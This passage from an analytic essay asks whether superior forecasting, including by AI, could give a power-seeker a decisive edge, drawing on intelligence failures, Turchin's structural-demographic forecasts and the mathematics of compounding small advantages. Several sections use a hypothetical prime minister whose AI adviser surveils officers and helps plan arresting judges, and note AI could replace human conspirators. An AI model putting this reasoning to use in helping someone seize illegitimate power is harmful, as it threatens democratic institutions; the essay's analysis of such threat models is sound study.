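In 1941 American codebreakers were reading many of Japan's secret diplomatic messages, yet the Japanese attack on the fleet at Pearl Harbor on 7 December took the United States by surprise. The historian Roberta Wohlstetter, in *Pearl Harbor* (1962), explained the surprise by distinguishing signals, which pointed to the attack, from noise, which pointed elsewhere or meant nothing. The signals were spread across several agencies, and nobody had them all. Other reports suggested that Japan would advance southward or into Siberia, and officials in Washington were also receiving a great deal of news about the war in Europe.

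The CIA's *Book review of Pearl Harbor* summarises the book's evidence on how officials handled the signals. Only a few people saw the decoded messages, and only briefly. Each assumed the others would interpret them the same way. Officials expected a seaborne attack and had a list of likely targets, but Pearl Harbor wasn't on it. American forces had also gone on alert in June, July and October, and these alerts affected how people reacted in December. Brenner adds that senior officers had refused to run a war game about an attack on Pearl Harbor because they thought such an attack too improbable.

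A machine that could read every agency's files at once would have overcome some of these obstacles. But Japan was also hiding its real signals and planting false ones, and it didn't make its final decision to attack until the last minute. Before then, even a spy in the Japanese cabinet could have reported only that an attack was possible. Wohlstetter concluded that governments need plans that work without certainty, and she thought attackers had an even greater advantage than in 1941. L. B. Kirkpatrick, who reviewed her book for the CIA, thought this too gloomy, because American intelligence had since corrected many of the weaknesses she described.

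### Israel in 1973 and the trouble with remedies

Egypt and Syria attacked Israel on 6 October 1973, the Jewish holy day of Yom Kippur. Israeli military intelligence had seen Egyptian troops massing at the Suez Canal and knew that the families of Soviet advisers were leaving both countries. But Egypt was holding a military exercise, which seemed to explain the troops. The analysts also trusted a theory, which Israelis later called "the concept", that Egypt wouldn't go to war until it had aircraft or missiles able to strike deep inside Israel, and that Syria wouldn't fight without Egypt.

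The concept rested on good intelligence and had once been correct. It went out of date in late 1972, when Egypt's president, Anwar Sadat, decided to fight a limited war that didn't require those weapons. The night before the attack, a well-placed Egyptian source told Israel that war would begin the next day, which left too little time to mobilise the reserves. The official inquiry, the Agranat Commission, blamed the analysts' attachment to the concept and recommended removing the head of military intelligence and the army's chief of staff.

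Reformers also wanted more agencies to assess the evidence, so that the prime minister would not depend on military intelligence alone. Betts (1978), in *Analysis, War, and Decision*, matched their proposals to American equivalents, such as a director of central intelligence and a research bureau in the foreign ministry. The United States had already tried these arrangements, and its agencies also failed to foresee the war.

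Betts argued that no reorganisation can prevent intelligence failures, because the evidence is ambiguous, reforms decay, and leaders often dismiss correct estimates. He also thought most remedies create new errors. If a government always acts on the worst case, it will respond to many false alarms and may frighten its neighbours. If it gives rival views equal resources and influence, it strengthens wrong arguments along with right ones. Another remedy is to set up centres that bring together analysts from several agencies. According to the CIA's review of his later book, *Enemies of Intelligence*, Betts warned that these centres reduce competition between analysts and become large bureaucracies themselves.

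It is hard to choose a rule for weighing raw intelligence reports against finished analyses, because trusting the raw reports would have helped in October 1973 but hurt in the Cyprus crisis of 1974. In 1973, officials disregarded fresh warning signs because finished analyses played down the chance of war. In 1974, American decision-makers concentrated on the latest raw reports instead of the finished analyses, and a Senate committee thought this had contributed to another failure.

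### 7 October 2023

After 1973, Israeli military intelligence set up a department to challenge its own prevailing view. The department still existed fifty years later, when Hamas and its allies broke through the border fence from Gaza on 7 October 2023, killed about 1,200 people and took about 250 hostages.

The *New York Times* reported that Israel had obtained Hamas's battle plan more than a year before the October 2023 attack. The plan described a rocket barrage, drones to disable the cameras and automatic guns along the border, and fighters crossing on foot, on motorcycles and by paraglider. Officers believed Hamas wanted to carry out such an attack but lacked the ability. In July 2023 an analyst warned that a Hamas training exercise closely matched the plan, but a colonel responsible for Gaza dismissed the scenario as imaginary. The night before the attack, Israeli intelligence noticed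 that Hamas members had switched on dozens of Israeli SIM cards, but they had done this before without attacking.

The army's own inquiry, published in February 2025, found that the army had wrongly believed Hamas was deterred and preferred calm. The Shin Bet, Israel's domestic security service, admitted that it had failed to treat the plan as a real threat. As in 1973, the analysts had a theory about what the enemy wanted, and they gave each warning sign a harmless explanation that fitted the theory. But this time they also had the enemy's plan. A reader with the same files could have judged the attack much more likely than Israel's commanders did, even without knowing the date.

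Wirtz (2024), in *Are Intelligence Failures Still Inevitable?*, describes Betts's work as a paradox in which accurate signals always exist before a major intelligence failure, yet such failures are inevitable. This supports the ceiling argument less than it seems to, because a better strategist could still fail less often even if some failures are inevitable. Betts attributes most major failures to the psychology of leaders rather than to missing evidence, so the errors he describes are mainly human ones that could be reduced.

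### Iran had no plan to steal

A small group planned each of the surprise attacks of 1941, 1973 and 2023, and a good enough spy could have stolen the plan. The Iranian revolution had no such plan to steal, because millions of people were deciding whether to join protests, often by watching one another.

In 1979, the political scientist Robert Jervis studied for the CIA why it had failed to predict the fall of the Shah of Iran. In *Why Intelligence Fails* (Jervis, 2010), he rejects the common explanation that the agency got most of its information from the Shah's secret police. He found serious errors in the analysis, but thought that correcting them would only have made the CIA less certain that the Shah was safe, not led it to predict his fall. He also doubts that an earlier warning would have changed much, because American officials disagreed deeply about what to do and outsiders had little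 influence over events inside Iran.

His conclusion supports the ceiling argument better than Pearl Harbor does, at least for analysts with the information available in 1978. It also implies a limit on what a planner can gain by stealing secrets. If the prime minister's adviser bugs every opposition office, it may discover a plot by twelve officers, but it won't find out when a million people will lose their fear of the police.

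### What the successes look like

Jervis warns that studying only failures can't show what causes them, because the same features may be present in successes. Suppose analysts dismiss 500 alarming reports in a year, and 499 turn out to be false. An inquiry into the attack that the other report predicted will find that analysts ignored a warning. It may recommend taking such reports more seriously, but it won't examine the 499 that analysts were right to dismiss. Jervis also says that nobody can estimate how often intelligence fails, because both the failures and the opportunities to fail are hard to count.

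Mandel and Barnes (2014), in *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, avoided this problem by scoring 1,514 ordinary forecasts that 15 Canadian government analysts of the Middle East and Africa made between March 2005 and December 2011. The analysts gave each forecast a numerical probability in internal versions of their reports. One forecast gave a 10% chance that either of two countries would decide to launch an offensive war in the next six months.

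The forecasts were on the right side of 50% in 94% of cases. Their average Brier score was 0.074, compared with 0.240 for always predicting the base rate. They accounted for 76% of the variation in outcomes, whereas the best forecasters in Tetlock's first study managed about 20%. The analysts were also too cautious. Mandel and Barnes found that changing every 75% to 90% and every 25% to 10%, with similar changes elsewhere on the scale, would have improved the scores. About a fifth of the numerical forecasts were too vague to score clearly, but including them with partial marks raised the average Brier score only to 0.090.

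Tetlock and Mellers (2014), in *Judging political judgment*, replied that these forecasts may have been easy. About 96% looked less than a year ahead, and more than half scored almost perfectly. Outside experts rated the forecasts' difficulty only after the events, when they could have known the answers. Tetlock and Mellers also note that the best teams in their own tournament had similar scores over similar periods, so the Canadian result fits other evidence that forecasters show skill months ahead.

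A forecaster with a good average can also miss the events that matter most. Betts repeats a story about a British official who reputedly served from 1903 to 1950, denied every year that war was coming, and was wrong only twice, about the two world wars. He was right about 96% of the time, a better rate than the Canadians'. If we treat each denial as a forecast of 0%, his Brier score is about 0.04. A forecaster who gave war its base rate every year would have scored slightly better, so the official's record shows no skill.

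The American warnings before Russia invaded Ukraine on 24 February 2022 show that intelligence services can also predict an attack correctly. By early December 2021, American officials were describing Russian plans for an offensive with up to 175,000 troops. They later published details of pretexts that they said Russia was preparing, and on 18 February President Biden said he was convinced that Vladimir Putin had decided to invade. Russia denied planning an invasion and announced that some troops were going home. French intelligence had seen the same build-up but thought an invasion would do Russia too much harm to be worthwhile.

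This forecast covered about three months and was easier to make because Russia's army was too large to hide. It also concerned only whether Russia would attack. Many American officials expected Kyiv to fall within days, as the Russian government apparently did, and both were wrong. By discovering Putin's intention, the Americans could tell when the war would start, but not how well Ukraine would fight.

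### Why a warning that works looks false

A correct warning can look like a false alarm. If the defender acts on it, the attacker may see that he has lost the advantage of surprise and cancel the attack. Betts quotes Avi Shlaim, a historian of the 1973 war, who observed that such successes may be indistinguishable from failures.

Suppose analysts give a 60% chance of attack in each of ten crises, and they are exactly right about what would happen if the government did nothing. The government mobilises every time, which cuts the chance to 10%. On average, one attack takes place and mobilising prevents five, but the analysts seem to have been wrong nine times. Their forecasts then get an average Brier score of 0.34, worse than answering 50% every time, so a government that judged them by this record would stop listening to its best analysts.

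Something similar happened in Israel. Its commanders thought an attack was more likely in May 1973 than they did in October. The chief of staff, David Elazar, took the danger seriously in May, but no attack came. Betts, citing another scholar, reports that Elazar lost credibility and could no longer argue effectively against the intelligence officers in October, when he was right. An attack that Egypt had postponed would have looked the same to Israel as one it had never ordered.

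Analysts would avoid some of the blame if they forecast what would happen under each choice the government could make. But each crisis would test only one of those forecasts, so the government would need many more crises to tell good analysts from nervous ones. Tetlock and Mellers describe how agencies respond to blame by raising the alarm more readily after missing an attack and less readily after a false alarm, without getting better at telling real threats from false ones. American agencies discovered after the 1991 Gulf War that they had underestimated Iraq's nuclear programme, then overestimated it before the 2003 war.

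An attacker can exploit this by moving troops to the border every spring and sending them home again, until the defender stops treating the deployment as a sign of attack.

### Would AI end surprise?

Brenner argues that AI would not prevent intelligence failures. AI systems often lack the data that matter, because countries such as North Korea are hard to spy on and laws and secrecy rules keep agencies from sharing what they have. Opponents will also use AI to produce large amounts of false evidence. Systems trained on the past may repeat an error that CIA analysts made before the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. The United States had flown no spy planes over Cuba for 38 days, and the analysts reasoned that the Soviet Union had never put offensive missiles in a place like Cuba before and so had not done it this time.

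He also recalls a paradox associated with Michael Handel, a scholar of surprise: the riskier an attack seems, the less the defender expects it, and so the less risky it becomes. The French made this kind of error about Ukraine. The CIA made it about Cuba, according to Sherman Kent, who led the agency's estimates at the time. Jervis quotes him as saying that the analysts couldn't believe the Soviet leader would make such a mistake. A planner that assumes its opponents will choose sensibly will fail to anticipate the actions of those who don't.

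Brenner's points about missing and false data apply to any planner, however intelligent. His point about closed minds is weaker, because when a leader ignores a machine's warning, the limit is the leader's judgment, not the machine's foresight. He accepts in *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Surprise* (Brenner, 2026) that AI will improve short-term political forecasting. Surprise attacks are short-term events, so better forecasting could make some of them rarer even if AI never eliminates them.

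Li, Li and Zhou (2026), in *When AI Navigates the Fog of War*, tested how AI models interpret the war between Iran and the United States and Israel that began on 28 February 2026. They chose 11 moments between 27 February and 6 March, gave five models news articles meant to predate each one, and asked 42 questions with checkable answers. The score was 1 minus the average gap between the stated probability and the outcome, so answering 50% every time would score 0.50. The models averaged 0.72. They scored highest, 0.79, on economic questions, such as whether gas prices would rise, and scored 0.67 on political signals and the behaviour of Iran's leaders.

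The models' scores for the eve of the war imply these probabilities:

| Model | The United States strikes Iran | It puts sanctions or diplomacy before force |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 90% | 36% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 85% | 41% |
| Qwen3.5 | 80% | 60% |
| GPT-5.4 | 75% | 60% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash | 75% | 65% |

All five models assigned strikes a high probability, but three also assigned a probability above 50% to the United States putting sanctions or diplomacy first. The two outcomes nearly exclude each other, so their probabilities shouldn't add up to much more than 100%. Li and colleagues suggest that reports of progress in the talks then under way in Geneva misled some models.

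The test is weaker evidence than its design suggests, because later news leaked into it. When Claude put the chance of Iranian retaliation at 95%, supposedly with only the news up to the first strikes, its answer mentioned that Iran had already fired at American bases and had a new supreme leader, whose succession Li and colleagues date to 3 March. One question for 27 February also named the American operation, which was a strong hint. And the United States had assembled its largest force in the region since 2003, in full view of the press. The study therefore shows that AI models could follow a public crisis fairly well, but not that they could have uncovered a secret plan like Japan's in 1941. Newer models may do better at both.

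### The plotter's advantage

Jervis describes intelligence as a game between hiders and finders in which the hiders usually have the easier job. Only a few people may know the hiders' intentions, which can change quickly. Deception is easy, and finders who know it is possible have reason to doubt even accurate information.

This matters for the ceiling argument because how unpredictable an event is depends on who is predicting it. Suppose a prime minister plans to arrest the judges of the constitutional court on one of the next hundred nights. The judges' supporters can surround the courthouse for only five nights before they have to go back to work. If they know nothing about the date, they have a 5% chance of being there on the right night. If they can narrow it down to ten nights, the chance rises to 50%. The prime minister chooses the date, so he only needs to predict that the police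 will obey him that night.

Some of the unpredictability of politics therefore helps someone who wants to seize power, because it protects a plotter from a cleverer defender, much as tossing coins protected the auditor from the aide. A defender with a superhuman analyst could still narrow down the date of the attempt by noticing cancelled police leave or an unusual fuel order, and would gain more from its analyst's intelligence than the plotter would from his own.

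A plot is harder to keep secret when more people know about it. If each person who knows the plan has an independent 2% chance of giving it away, a plot with twenty conspirators has a 33% chance of being exposed, and one with a hundred has an 87% chance. A plotter who used AI systems to do the work of eighty of those hundred people would be much less likely to be exposed, even if the systems had no more foresight than the people they replaced.

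Surprise also does little to help a plotter foresee what happens after he strikes. Japan achieved complete surprise at Pearl Harbor but lost the war. Egyptian troops crossed the Suez Canal in a surprise attack in 1973, but within three weeks Israeli troops had crossed it too and surrounded an Egyptian army. A prime minister who plans to arrest the judges may know exactly when he will do it and still have no idea whether the country will accept it a month later.

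If a coup plotter succeeds, his own officers can then choose when to move against him, and he has to watch for a coup every night he is in power. His AI adviser can read their messages, but it will also flag loyal officers who complain or meet in private. Each loyal officer he arrests gives the others a reason to plot against him.

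## Can waves of instability be predicted decades ahead?

Jervis doubted that analysts with the evidence of 1978 could have predicted the fall of the Shah. Peter Turchin agrees that nobody can foresee the event that sets off a revolution, but he thinks the underlying causes build up over decades and can be measured. Researchers in his field, which he calls cliodynamics, build mathematical models of how societies change and test them on databases of past societies. If Turchin is right, a planner could see a wave of unrest coming ten or twenty years away, while early-warning models forecast only a few years ahead.

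### Pressures and triggers

The field's main account of unrest is structural-demographic theory, set out in 1991 by Jack Goldstone, who was later a leading author of the Task Force's model. Turchin and Korotayev (2020), in *The 2010 structural-demographic forecast for the 2010–2020 decade*, compare revolutions to earthquakes. In both, pressure builds slowly and somewhat predictably until a sudden event, the trigger, releases it.

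The pressure starts when ordinary people's incomes fall behind the rest of the economy, which Turchin calls popular immiseration. According to Slate Star Codex's summary of the theory, this happens in farming societies when the population outgrows the land. Landowners and employers gain what workers lose, so more people become rich enough to want power. But the number of ministries, judgeships and seats in parliament hardly grows, so more of these people miss out, which Turchin calls elite overproduction. Some of them turn against the government, and they have the money and education to organise the discontented poor. Meanwhile the state borrows more and loses public trust, which leaves it less able to buy off or suppress its opponents.

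Turchin and Korotayev consider competition within the elite the most important of these causes. They say raising living standards doesn't end a period of unrest until the surplus of would-be leaders has shrunk too.

### The political stress index

Goldstone combined the three pressures into a single number. Turchin's version for the modern United States is:

Political stress index = mass mobilisation potential × elite mobilisation potential × state fiscal distress

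Mass mobilisation potential represents how ready ordinary people are to revolt. It is GDP per person divided by a worker's pay, multiplied by the share of the population living in cities and by the share aged 20 to 29. Elite mobilisation potential is GDP per person divided by the elite's average income, multiplied by the number of elite members per government post. State fiscal distress is the national debt as a share of GDP, multiplied by the share of people who distrust the government.

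Suppose the prime minister's country changes over twenty years as shown below. Half the population works throughout, and the other inputs stay the same.

| | Before | After | Index multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worker's pay, relative to GDP per person | 50% | 40% | 1.25 |
| Elite, as a share of the population | 1% | 1.2% | 1.35 |
| National debt, as a share of GDP | 60% | 80% | 1.33 |
| People who distrust the government | 50% | 60% | 1.20 |
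| **All four together** | | | **2.70** |

No input changed by more than a third, but the index rose by 170%. The elite grew by 20% but raised the index by 35%, because a bigger elite makes both posts and money scarcer. Each post has 20% more candidates. In the model, the elite receives everything that workers don't, so its share of GDP rises from 75% to 80% as the workers' share falls from 25% to 20%. But the elite's share is split among 20% more people, so average elite income falls by 11% relative to GDP per person.

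Much of the rise in the index comes from multiplying the four factors together. Averaging their increases would give a rise of 28%. Multiplying makes sense if each pressure is dangerous mainly in combination with the others, as when an angry population finds leaders and faces a bankrupt government. But it also magnifies errors, so if each factor is 10% too high, the index is 46% too high.

The components also overlap. Turchin calculated the growth of the American elite from the relative wage instead of counting its members. He used an equation in which the elite expands whenever that wage is below a certain level, and estimated the equation's constants from data. So a fall in the relative wage raises mass mobilisation potential at once and elite mobilisation potential over the following years. And the index has no natural units, so it shows whether pressure is rising, but not how likely a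 revolution is or how many riots to expect.

### The forecast of 2010

In a 2010 letter to *Nature*, Turchin wrote that the United States and western Europe were "likely" to become less stable over the next decade. He also pointed to a shorter cycle in American political violence, which had peaked around 1870, 1920 and 1970, so another peak seemed due around 2020. He gave no probability and didn't say how he would measure instability. He published the details of the American model three years later.

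Turchin and Korotayev checked the forecast using the Cross-National Time-Series Data Archive, which has yearly figures for more than 200 countries. They counted peaceful anti-government demonstrations of at least 100 people and riots, defined as violent clashes involving more than 100 people, between 1946 and 2018. They left out other measures, such as purges and revolutions, because these are too rare in rich democracies to show a trend.

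In the United States, demonstrations and riots spiked in the late 1960s, stayed low until 2010, and then increased roughly tenfold. Britain followed the same pattern after 2010, although its earlier peak came in the 1980s. Peaceful demonstrations outnumbered riots five to one in the United States after 2010, whereas riots had dominated the 1960s. Turchin and Korotayev concluded that the models had accurately predicted events in both countries. They finished the analysis in January 2020, before the protests over the police killing of George Floyd that May. In a postscript, they describe the killing as a trigger and say that nobody could have predicted the pandemic.

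Unrest did rise in America, but the evidence that the theory explains the rise is weaker than the paper's conclusion suggests. The paper compares the archive's riot counts with a separate database and finds similar trends, but only up to 2010, so that check doesn't cover the increase. The British model dates from 2017, when most of the decade was over. France, Italy and Spain saw a similar rise after 2010, but nobody had calculated the index for them. If unrest rises in five countries at once, the cause may be something they shared, such as the financial crisis of 2008, rather than pressures that had built up separately in each.

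### A test with numbers

In January 2017, Turchin made a much more exact prediction in *A Quantitative Prediction for Political Violence in the 2020s*. He expected more than 100 deadly political events in the United States in five years, and more than five deaths per million people. He wrote that the theory was wrong if violence didn't pass these thresholds by 2025. He also warned that modern medicine saves many gunshot victims who would once have died, and that one bombing can distort the death count.

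The theory narrowly passed the half of Turchin's 2017 test that counted events and clearly failed the half that counted deaths. Turchin (2026), in *Revisiting a 2017 Prediction*, reported that the latest five-year count of events had just passed 100 and called the prediction fulfilled, but didn't discuss the threshold for deaths. Seshat's *US Political Violence Database*, part of a large collection of historical data that Turchin helped to found, lists the events. The latest hundred, from October 2020 to July 2025, killed 353 people, or about one per million, while reaching the threshold would have taken nearly 1,700 deaths. Medicine could explain the shortfall only if it had saved about four in five of the people who would otherwise have died.

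Even the first half depends on what counts as political. The database classifies 86 of the hundred events as terrorism, which it defines broadly enough to include attacks on a school, a business or society as a whole. The deadliest is the 2022 school shooting in Uvalde, Texas. Only 21 of the hundred have a political, racial, ethnic or anti-government label, though more than half have no label of this kind. One shooting in Jacksonville, Florida, seems to appear twice, under consecutive dates, which matters because the total has only just passed 100. The count could also rise, since Seshat describes the list as unfinished and asks readers to report missing events.

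The database already included such shootings when Turchin made the prediction, so he didn't change the definition to get this result. But in 2017 a reader of his blog, Mike Alexander, compared the database with a list of mass shootings and estimated that the country was already having about 70 rampage attacks every five years. Anyone who expected mass shootings to become more common could have predicted a count near 100 without the theory. In the same discussion, Turchin described political instability as violence between groups and said it has different causes from violence between individuals. He has since acknowledged that individual attackers dominate the current wave.

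Other counts differ. The Cato Institute found only 208 people who killed anyone in politically motivated attacks on American soil between 1975 and 2025, or about 20 every five years. Stephens (2025), a reporter, found trackers showing that political violence had fallen since about 2020. By contrast, the Stimson Center's *Is America Headed for Revolution?* (2025) used Turchin's database to count seven assassinations in 2020–2024, more than at the peak of the 1960s but half as many as in the late 1860s. According to Liberal Currents' *The Return of Political Violence*, violence is far below its level in America's worst periods, but the trend resembles the start of those periods.

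### Selected crises and rival causes

Turchin relies on more than the American forecast. He and Korotayev list about twenty detailed studies, from the crises of ancient Rome to the Arab Spring in Egypt. Turchin told Salon (2023) that his group had analysed a couple of hundred societies entering and leaving crises.

Studying only crises can't show how often the same pressures don't lead to one. Suppose the index was high before all of twenty revolutions. If it was also high in 40 out of 80 quiet generations, a high index would mean only a one-in-three chance of revolution. The list does include one near miss. Revolution seemed possible in Britain during Chartism, a mass movement for the vote, but didn't happen. A fair test would need many more such cases, chosen without knowing how they ended.

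The shorter cycle has a similar weakness. *Dynamics of political instability in the United States, 1780–2010* (Turchin, 2012) found it in a record of 1,590 violent events, but those 230 years have room for fewer than five fifty-year cycles. The peak expected around 1820 is missing. Turchin and Korotayev explain that favourable conditions apparently suppressed it, which may be true, but a similar explanation could excuse almost any missing peak. The longer cycle also leaves the date of the next peak somewhat open. A post on the blog Overcoming Bias, responding to coverage of Turchin's work in *Nature* and *New Scientist*, noted that his long-term indicators suggested an American peak around 2040, and concluded that his evidence should "mildly" raise expectations of instability around either date.

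Critics also object that immiseration can mean too many things. *The Structural-Demographic State of America II* (Turchin 2025) reports that the real median wage in the United States rose by 25% between the late 1990s and 2024. But the index uses pay relative to GDP per person, so if GDP per person grew by 50% over the same period, the relative wage fell by a sixth. Turchin had published that formula by 2013, so he didn't invent it to explain away the rise. The formula can't settle whether falling behind the economy makes people rebel even while their pay buys more.

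The same rise in violence could have other causes. *The Rise of Political Violence in the United States* (Kleinfeld, 2021) emphasises polarisation and the spread of once-radical ideas among ordinary people. Turchin could reply that polarisation is itself a result of elites competing for power. To separate these explanations, researchers would need to find countries where Turchin's index was low and polarisation high, or the reverse, and record their predictions before the outcomes were known.

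In *A Structural-Demographic Analysis of Japan* (2025), Orlandi and Turchin calculated the index from the 1990s onwards, projected it to 2050 under several policies, and promised to check the results in ten years. A similar analysis of Chile followed in November 2026, and Turchin's group plans forecasts for twelve more countries. Turchin and Korotayev accept that forecasts for connected countries aren't independent tests, but argue that a few successful ones still add to confidence in a theory that has already explained past crises it wasn't designed to fit.

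### Against a simple trend

Turchin's strongest reply to sceptics is that his forecast went against the trend. By 2010, violent unrest in the countries he studied had been declining for 25 to 40 years, and well-known writers such as Steven Pinker were arguing that violence was in long-term decline. But a forecaster could have used simple rules other than extending the trend. If "likely" meant 75%, the Brier scores for the question "Will instability grow in the 2010s?" might look like this, with invented probabilities for the other three rules.

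| Rule | Chance of growth | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| The decline will continue | 20% | 0.64 |
| Toss a coin | 50% | 0.25 |
| Unrest near zero has little room to fall | 70% | 0.09 |
| Turchin's forecast | 75% | 0.06 |

Turchin's forecast easily beats the trend but barely beats a forecast based only on the fact that unrest was unusually low. This comparison also rests on a single question. Suppose a reader in 2010 gave the theory a 20% chance of being right and thought that, if it was right, unrest was 90% likely to grow. If unrest otherwise had a 50% chance of growing, seeing it grow should have raised the reader's confidence in the theory to 31%. If unrest otherwise had only a 20% chance of growing, the reader's confidence should have risen to 53%.

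A forecast covering many countries would be easier to judge. Cincotta (2021) assessed one that he and a colleague began at the US National Intelligence Council in 2007. It used population projections and a simple statistical model to forecast the rise and fall of democracies between 2010 and 2020. He thought it did surprisingly well, though it predicted too much liberalisation in a decade when democracy was retreating. Structural-demographic theorists could use a forecast like this as a benchmark to test whether including wages, elites and debt improves on forecasts based on age structure alone.

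### Knowing the decade

Suppose the theory is right, and a rising index means the yearly chance of a serious crisis is going up from 2% to 6%. The chance of at least one crisis in the next ten years is 46% instead of 18%. Knowing this would help an extremist in opposition, who could spend the quiet years building a party and winning friends in the army. But it would give him little advantage over rivals, who could work out the same index from public statistics. A superhuman planner might devise a better index, but it would have to wait a decade or more to find out whether its forecasts came true.

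The index also doesn't show who will win. In *How Do Societies End “End Times”?*, Turchin (2025) compares a society approaching a crisis to a heavy ball rolling down a narrow valley. At the crisis the valley opens out and the ball can go in many directions, so the outcome could be anything from peaceful reform to complete collapse. The side that commits most of the violence can also change. In the United States it was mostly the right in the 1950s and the left in the 1960s and 1970s, and it has changed several times since (Carnegie Endowment, 2026). In *Human Unpredictability is Overrated*, Turchin (2026) says large groups are often easier to predict than individuals, but agrees that chaos prevents accurate predictions of societies far into the future.

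A power-seeker who knows which decade will be unstable still has to recognise the right moment to act. Callen, Levy and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Critical Junctures as They Unfold*, trained a language model to find signs of uncertainty about political institutions in *The Times* of London. Their measure picked up the approach of the First World War earlier than established risk indices did. The prime minister could use it to learn that his country's institutions had become unsettled, but he would still have to judge which of his moves would succeed. In his 2017 post, Turchin wrote that what people really need is the ability to predict the consequences of their interventions, which means making causal forecasts.

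The prime minister would also inherit the pressures that helped him take power. According to Turchin and Korotayev, violent periods typically last 10 to 15 years, so he could face a decade of unrest as ruler. If the theory is right, he could reduce the pressures by raising wages and shrinking the elite. But higher wages would take years to have much effect, and trying to shrink the elite would make enemies of the people best placed to remove him.

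## Do small advantages on each decision add up to a decisive one?

Even a power-seeker who knew which decade would bring a crisis would have to win many smaller struggles during it, such as votes, appointments, court cases and negotiations. Winning these rarely requires a forecast of more than a few months. So a planner that was only slightly better at each short-term decision might still be far ahead after five years, even if nobody can predict politics over that long a period.

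*Complexity no Bar to AI*, an online essay, argues that small advantages add up, against the view that smarter machines would gain little because hard problems need steeply rising amounts of computing power. In its main example, the best chess program of 2016 would have won about 94% of games against world champion Magnus Carlsen at his peak, and about 99.8% of five-game matches. But 94% is already a very large advantage, and a player with a 55% chance in each game would win only 59% of five-game matches. The best AI systems only roughly match the best human forecasters, so a lead of a few percentage points on each decision is a more cautious assumption for politics.

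### Many contests or one

Suppose two equally good strategists would each have a 50% chance of winning each contest, and the prime minister's adviser raises his chance to 55%. Suppose also that the contests are independent, so the result of one doesn't change the odds in the next.

| Number of contests | Chance of winning most of them |
|---|---|
| 1 | 55% |
| 11 | 63% |
| 101 | 84% |
| 1,001 | 99.9% |

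The chance rises because skill adds up faster than luck. In 101 contests, the prime minister can expect about ten more wins than losses, and luck typically shifts that lead by about ten either way. In 1,001 contests, he can expect a lead of about 100, and luck typically shifts it by only about 31. The Marquis de Condorcet published the same mathematics in 1785 to show when a majority vote gives the right answer, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems*. If jurors judge independently and each is right more often than not, the chance of a correct majority approaches certainty as the jury grows.

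Struggles for power usually end when one side has nothing left to fight with, not after a fixed number of rounds. They can be modeled as what mathematicians call gambler's ruin, in which each side starts with some number of stakes and the loser of each round gives one to the winner until one side has them all.

| Stakes each side starts with | Stronger side wins | Weaker side wins | Average number of contests |
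|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55% | 45% | 1 |
| 5 | 73% | 27% | 23 |
| 10 | 88% | 12% | 76 |

The 73% comes from comparing each sequence of results in which the stronger side wins everything with the sequence made by swapping its wins and losses, in which that side loses everything. The winning sequence contains five more wins than losses, so it is (55/45)⁵, or about 2.7, times as likely as the losing one. This is true of every such pair, so the stronger side's overall odds are about 2.7 to 1, a 73% chance.

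Many small bets therefore favour the more skilled side, because luck tends to even out over them, while one large bet gives the weaker side its best chance. If the prime minister has the better adviser, he should avoid a single decisive showdown, and his rivals should try to force one, perhaps through a referendum on whether he stays in office.

Reserves matter as well as skill. A plotter with five stakes against a government with twenty would win 20% of the time if each contest were even, and 64% of the time if he had a 55% chance in each. But if he starts with only one stake, the same 55% chance in each contest gives him just an 18% chance of winning overall, because he will probably run out of stakes before he has been through enough contests for his small advantage to add up.

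### Betting too much

People with an advantage can still lose everything by risking too much at once. In *Rational Decision-Making Under Uncertainty*, Haghani and Dewey (2017) gave 61 people, mostly finance students and young professionals, $25 each to bet for half an hour on a simulated coin that they knew would land heads 60% of the time. They could win up to $250. Only 21% reached the maximum, 28% went bust, and eighteen players bet everything they had on a single flip. Haghani and Dewey calculated that someone who always bet between 10% and 20% of their money on heads would have reached the maximum 95% of the time.

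The Kelly formula gives the share of one's money to bet for the fastest long-run growth. For an even-money bet with a chance p of winning, that share is 2p − 1, which is 20% for a coin that wins 60% of the time and 10% for one that wins 55% of the time. Someone who bets 10% of their money each time and wins 55 bets out of 100 ends up with 65% more than they started with. Someone who bets 40% each time, with the same wins and losses, ends up with about 1% of what they started with.

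A politician often can't choose how much to risk. He can test a slogan in one town before using it nationally, but he can't attempt a coup without risking all of his freedom. Suppose each contest carries a 1% chance of a disaster that ends his career, such as prison or death. His chance of getting through 101 contests is then only 36%, even if he would win every contest that didn't end in disaster. Lenin failed for years before the First World War gave him an opportunity, and he could take it because none of those failures had ended his career.

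### Plans in which every step has to work

A strategist may also need to win every contest, not just most of them. If a plan requires winning all ten contests, a 55% chance in each gives a total chance of about 0.25%, compared with about 0.1% for a 50% chance in each. The edge more than doubles the chance of success, but the plan will still almost certainly fail.

Suppose a plan has ten steps that each have an 80% chance of working. All ten will work about 11% of the time. If a better planner raises each step to 90%, the chance that all ten work rises to 35%. That more than triples the chance of success, but failure is still more likely. An even chance of success requires about 93% at every step.

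Improving a planner's accuracy lets it complete many more steps when each step is already nearly certain to succeed. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) calculates that an AI system that gets each step right with probability p can complete ln(s)/ln(p) steps with an overall success rate of s. For an even chance of success, that is about 7 steps at 90% accuracy per step, 69 at 99% and 693 at 99.9%. So a planner that makes a tenth as many mistakes can carry out a plan about ten times as long. But this applies only to mistakes a planner can avoid. If a general has a 10% chance of changing sides for reasons nobody can foresee, even a perfect planner can't raise that step's chance of success above 90%.

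The formula assumes that the steps are independent, that they don't get harder as the plan goes on, and that the planner can't recover from a failed one. In tests on simple sums, Sinha and colleagues found that many language models became more likely to make a mistake after seeing their own earlier mistakes, though models that reasoned before answering did not. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, gave two models short tasks and tasks with twice as many steps, then compared their performance on the steps that both included. In all four experiments, the models did worse on those steps in the longer task, mostly because it also came with longer lists to read. Multiplying success rates measured on short tasks may therefore overestimate a long plan's chance of success, though it underestimates that chance if the planner can replan after each failure.

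### When a hundred decisions count as five

Suppose the prime minister's party has a 55% chance of winning each of 101 parliamentary seats. If the seats were independent, it would have an 84% chance of a majority. But a recession or a scandal affects all the seats at once, so the party tends to win or lose many of them together.

A correlation measures how closely results move together, from 0 if they are unrelated to 1 if they are always the same. If n decisions have a correlation of ρ, they carry as much information as n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent ones. For 100 decisions with a correlation of 0.2, that is 100/20.8, or about five. The party's chance of a majority falls to about 59%, hardly better than its chance in a single seat. Adding more seats wouldn't help much, because at this correlation any number of decisions carries no more information than five independent ones.

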